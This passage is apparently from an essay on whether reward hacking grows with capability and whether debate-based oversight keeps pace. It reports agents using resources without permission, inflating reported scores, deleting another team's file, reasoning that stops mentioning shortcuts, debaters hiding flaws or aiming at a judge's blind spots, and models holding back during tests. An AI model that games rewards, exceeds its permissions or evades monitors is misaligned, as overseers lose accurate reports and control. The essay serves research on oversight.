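Suppose success is worth 1 and the penalty for being caught breaking the rules is 2. An agent that follows the rules succeeds half the time and earns 0.5 on average. An agent that breaks them always succeeds, but the monitor catches it 20% of the time, so it earns 1 − 0.4, or 0.6, on average. Raising detection to 30% lowers that to 0.4, which makes obeying the better policy. But training can also teach the agent to evade the monitor, which lowers the chance of detection again. Baum therefore thinks better monitors help but don't remove the incentive to break the rules.

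*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) provides some evidence from agents trained on task reward. On one task, the trained agent did more verified work than before, but it did part of the extra work using resources it had no permission to use. On a repair task where the reward depended on a reported score, the score came close to its maximum while the agent made less progress on the repairs. Training also produced violations on some tasks where the original model had shown none.

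The first of those tasks shows how a rising trend can mislead. The agent became genuinely more productive but also broke the rules more often, so a researcher who measured only its output would have seen an improvement.

### Whether stronger models have to cheat

The newest models are the best evidence against the second premise. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from a tracker that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was still using.

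GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, cheated in 0.8% of the tests, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. If capability alone produced exploitation, a leading model should not cheat so rarely, so the developers' methods apparently matter a great deal.

Developers can change how much a model gains from finishing a task by any means. Baum and colleagues distinguish training that rewards only a finished task from training that also rewards an honest report that the task is impossible. The second kind gives a model less reason to cheat when it gets stuck, and they expect it to make violations rarer but not eliminate them.

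Sceptics reply to results like Gray Swan's that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. They conclude that no behavioural test can show how a model behaves when no one is watching. This is a fair caution about models that plan around oversight, but it goes too far if sceptics use it to dismiss every low rate of cheating, because high rates would then support the second premise while low rates could never count against it.

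Gray Swan's results count against the simple claim that stronger models cheat more. They are weaker evidence about what a model would do after long training against a particular judge, because the tracker tests finished models without training them further.

### Shortcuts that models stop mentioning

Cheating can also become more common while visible cheating declines. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which pressure against shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

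Over the run, terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features typical of cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that its reasoning left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The last two percentages are shares of the shortcuts, not of all solutions. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the 26% figure, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80.

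Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the original run, though there was only one run of each kind.

Training penalised some words, and the model used them less. It need not have planned to deceive its developers, but an overseer reading its reasoning would have seen fewer and fewer signs of a problem that was getting worse. This matters for the sceptic's argument because a lack of visible exploitation is poor evidence that there is none if the reward depended on those same signs.

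### Whether help for the overseer keeps up

The third premise concerns whether exploitation outpaces help. Kenton and colleagues accept that convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the task, which gives exploitation an early advantage. The opposed-goal games other than debate also became harder for a fixed overseer as its opponent grew stronger.

But Kenton and colleagues also make the best case against the premise. They think debate is more likely than other remedies to keep working as models improve, because it uses the trained model to help the judge. A stronger proposer makes more convincing mistakes, but the same improvement produces a stronger critic to expose them. The overseer had no such help in the games where it did badly.

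The critic can keep up only if exposing a mistake does not become much harder than hiding one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the original proposal, rests on the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one. A sceptic can therefore accept that critics improve and still doubt that the judge's decisions improve with them. Two well-developed arguments support this doubt. A liar may be able to hide a flaw where even a strong critic cannot find it, and a judge may misjudge a flaw that the critic has found.

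### Flaws that no one can find

In the theoretical version of debate, a debater supports a large claim by splitting it into smaller ones. The opponent picks the smaller claim it thinks is false, the debater splits that one, and they continue until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check, so the judge never has to read the whole argument. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect players, a judge with limited computing time could settle a huge class of problems this way, including many that it almost certainly could not solve alone.

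In 2020, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build an argument in which one step is false but no one, including the opponent, can tell which. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) give the example of splitting a simple arithmetic claim into smaller claims about prime numbers and discrete logarithms that can be extremely hard to check.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is false. An honest opponent may know the conclusion is wrong but still have to guess which step to attack. It would then have a 1% chance of guessing correctly, so the dishonest debater would win 99% of the time. Making both debaters stronger does not obviously help, since building such an argument may be much easier than finding its flaw.

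In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a solution called prover-estimator debate. The prover still splits its claim into smaller ones, but the opponent, now called the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then chooses which claim to examine next, and gains if the estimator's probability is badly wrong.

In the 100-step example, the estimator can give every step a 99% chance of being true, which is accurate for someone who cannot tell the steps apart. If the prover cannot find the flaw either, it cannot reliably show that the estimator is wrong about any step. The estimator has cast doubt on the whole argument without locating its flaw. If it treats the steps as independent, it gives the conclusion a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of being true.

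The same move could also hurt an honest prover. If all 100 steps are true and the estimator gives each one 99%, it is only slightly wrong about any single step, so the prover gains little by correcting it. Yet the conclusion gets only 37%. The guarantee therefore requires stable arguments, whose conclusions do not change much when the probabilities of the steps change slightly. It also assumes that the claim has a proof of manageable length and that the estimator responds to the prover as well as it can. It is not yet known whether people can put most important questions into this form.

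### The attempt to train a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou tried to train models to play this game. They used Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and questions about QuALITY stories. The prover split a claim such as "this is the correct answer" into smaller claims, and two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked the final ones. The estimator's penalty for each probability was

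(true value − estimated probability)²

where the true value is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. An estimator that always says 50% therefore gets a penalty of 0.25 every time. The researchers updated the estimator in every round and the prover in every fifth round, using reinforcement learning.

Neither model learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. In a published debate between the 3-billion-parameter models, the smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the story.

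Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are good in theory may not produce good behaviour through training. They describe the failure as structural and not just a result of using small models, but the evidence for that is weak. The models could not split a claim sensibly to begin with, and training the 8-billion-parameter version for 120 rounds took four days on the hardware available. Guan and Hou list small models and shallow debates among the limitations.

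The experiment also did not test obfuscation itself. The researchers had no set of arguments with hidden flaws and did not measure whether the prover hid any. The prover hardly changed during training, so it had little chance to learn how. The result shows that prover-estimator debate is difficult to set up, but not whether it would stop a capable prover from deceiving.

### Errors that a debater can aim for

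Even if a critic finds the flaw, the judge may be wrong about it. Random mistakes are a small problem, because a developer can ask the judge several times and take the most common verdict. Systematic mistakes are worse, because the judge repeats them and a debater can learn what they are.

In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris argues that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata shows that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

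A simple calculation shows how steering changes the odds. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of the small claims that could end a debate. If the debaters cannot influence which claim comes up, the judge is right 99% of the time. Now suppose a dishonest debater knows the blind spots and can choose among 100 lines of argument, each ending in a different claim. The chance that at least one of them leads to a mistake is

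1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

A judge can be highly accurate on average and still decide most debates wrongly when a debater knows its weaknesses. A more capable debater can probably find more lines of argument, so these errors may become more common as the gap in capability between debater and judge grows, even if the judge's average accuracy stays the same.

Real judges often err mostly in one direction. In 14 of the 20 combinations of models and procedures that Elasky and colleagues examined, at least 70% of the judge's errors were approvals of wrong solutions. A proposer could exploit this tendency without knowing anything else about the judge.

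Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. If three jurors vote, and each is independently wrong about 1% of claims, the majority is wrong about only 0.03%. The dishonest debater's chance of finding a mistake among 100 lines of argument then falls from 63% to about 3%. If all three jurors have the same blind spots, the chance stays at 63%. Voting can even amplify a bias that most people share.

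Carro and colleagues found some support for this in panels of seven model judges. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels that mixed different models and personas. In panels of identical models, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. But the debaters argued for fixed statements and could not search for claims the judges would get wrong. The researchers therefore say their results concern the average case, while Voudouris and the others consider the worst case crucial.

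Supporters of debate accept that the problem is serious. Irving separates two questions: whether the answer would be safe if people could check every branch of the argument, and whether training produces debaters that reach that answer. Irving writes that systematic human bias can make the answer unsafe even if people could check every branch, before the question about training arises. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also calls such errors a weak point and suggests changes to the debate procedure that would partly reduce them.

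How much exploitation is tolerable depends on the use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, also from the institute, deals with a model that does safety research inside a company, where a few mistakes would be acceptable. The sketch is not meant for extremely superhuman systems. The third premise would matter much less if developers kept to uses like internal safety research.

### What would count against the sceptic

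The sceptic's argument is worth taking seriously only if some result could count against it. For models that optimise without intent, several experiments could.

The most direct test would keep one judge fixed and train proposers and critics of increasing strength against it, well past the point where a run without a critic starts to fail. Researchers would use problems with known answers but keep those answers out of the reward. The sceptic predicts that, even with a critic, accuracy will peak earlier or fall further as the gap in strength between the judge and the models widens. If accuracy stayed near its peak at every gap, the third premise would be hard to defend. Kenton and colleagues have in effect tested one such gap, and their result favours debate.

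Researchers could also search for exploits deliberately by rewarding a model for wrong answers that get past both the judge and the critic, then repeating the search with stronger models on both sides. If the attacker's success rate fell as the models improved, help would be growing faster than exploitation. A search that found nothing would be convincing only if the same method had found exploits in a judge with known weaknesses.

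To test for obfuscated arguments, Guan and Hou suggest that models that have already learned the basic game hold deep debates with hidden flaws and steps that are much harder to check than to write. Success would answer the objection about obfuscated arguments, which debates about short stories cannot settle. To test for systematic errors, debaters should be free to choose their own line of argument, and researchers should report the judge's accuracy on the worst lines as well as the average.

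A model that plans around oversight is harder to test because it could hold back during all of these experiments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists this among the problems that debate must solve. The safety case needs some guarantee that debaters explore their options fully in training. If a model never tries a winning argument, it can't learn from it, and its critic can't learn to answer it.

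Researchers could still get some evidence by changing what a model believes about the overseer while keeping the task the same, much as *Why do models task game* did with DeepSeek v4 Pro. If stronger models behaved the same whether they expected a careful grader, a careless one or none, that would be evidence against the sceptic's view. It would be weaker evidence if the models could tell that the researchers had staged the difference.
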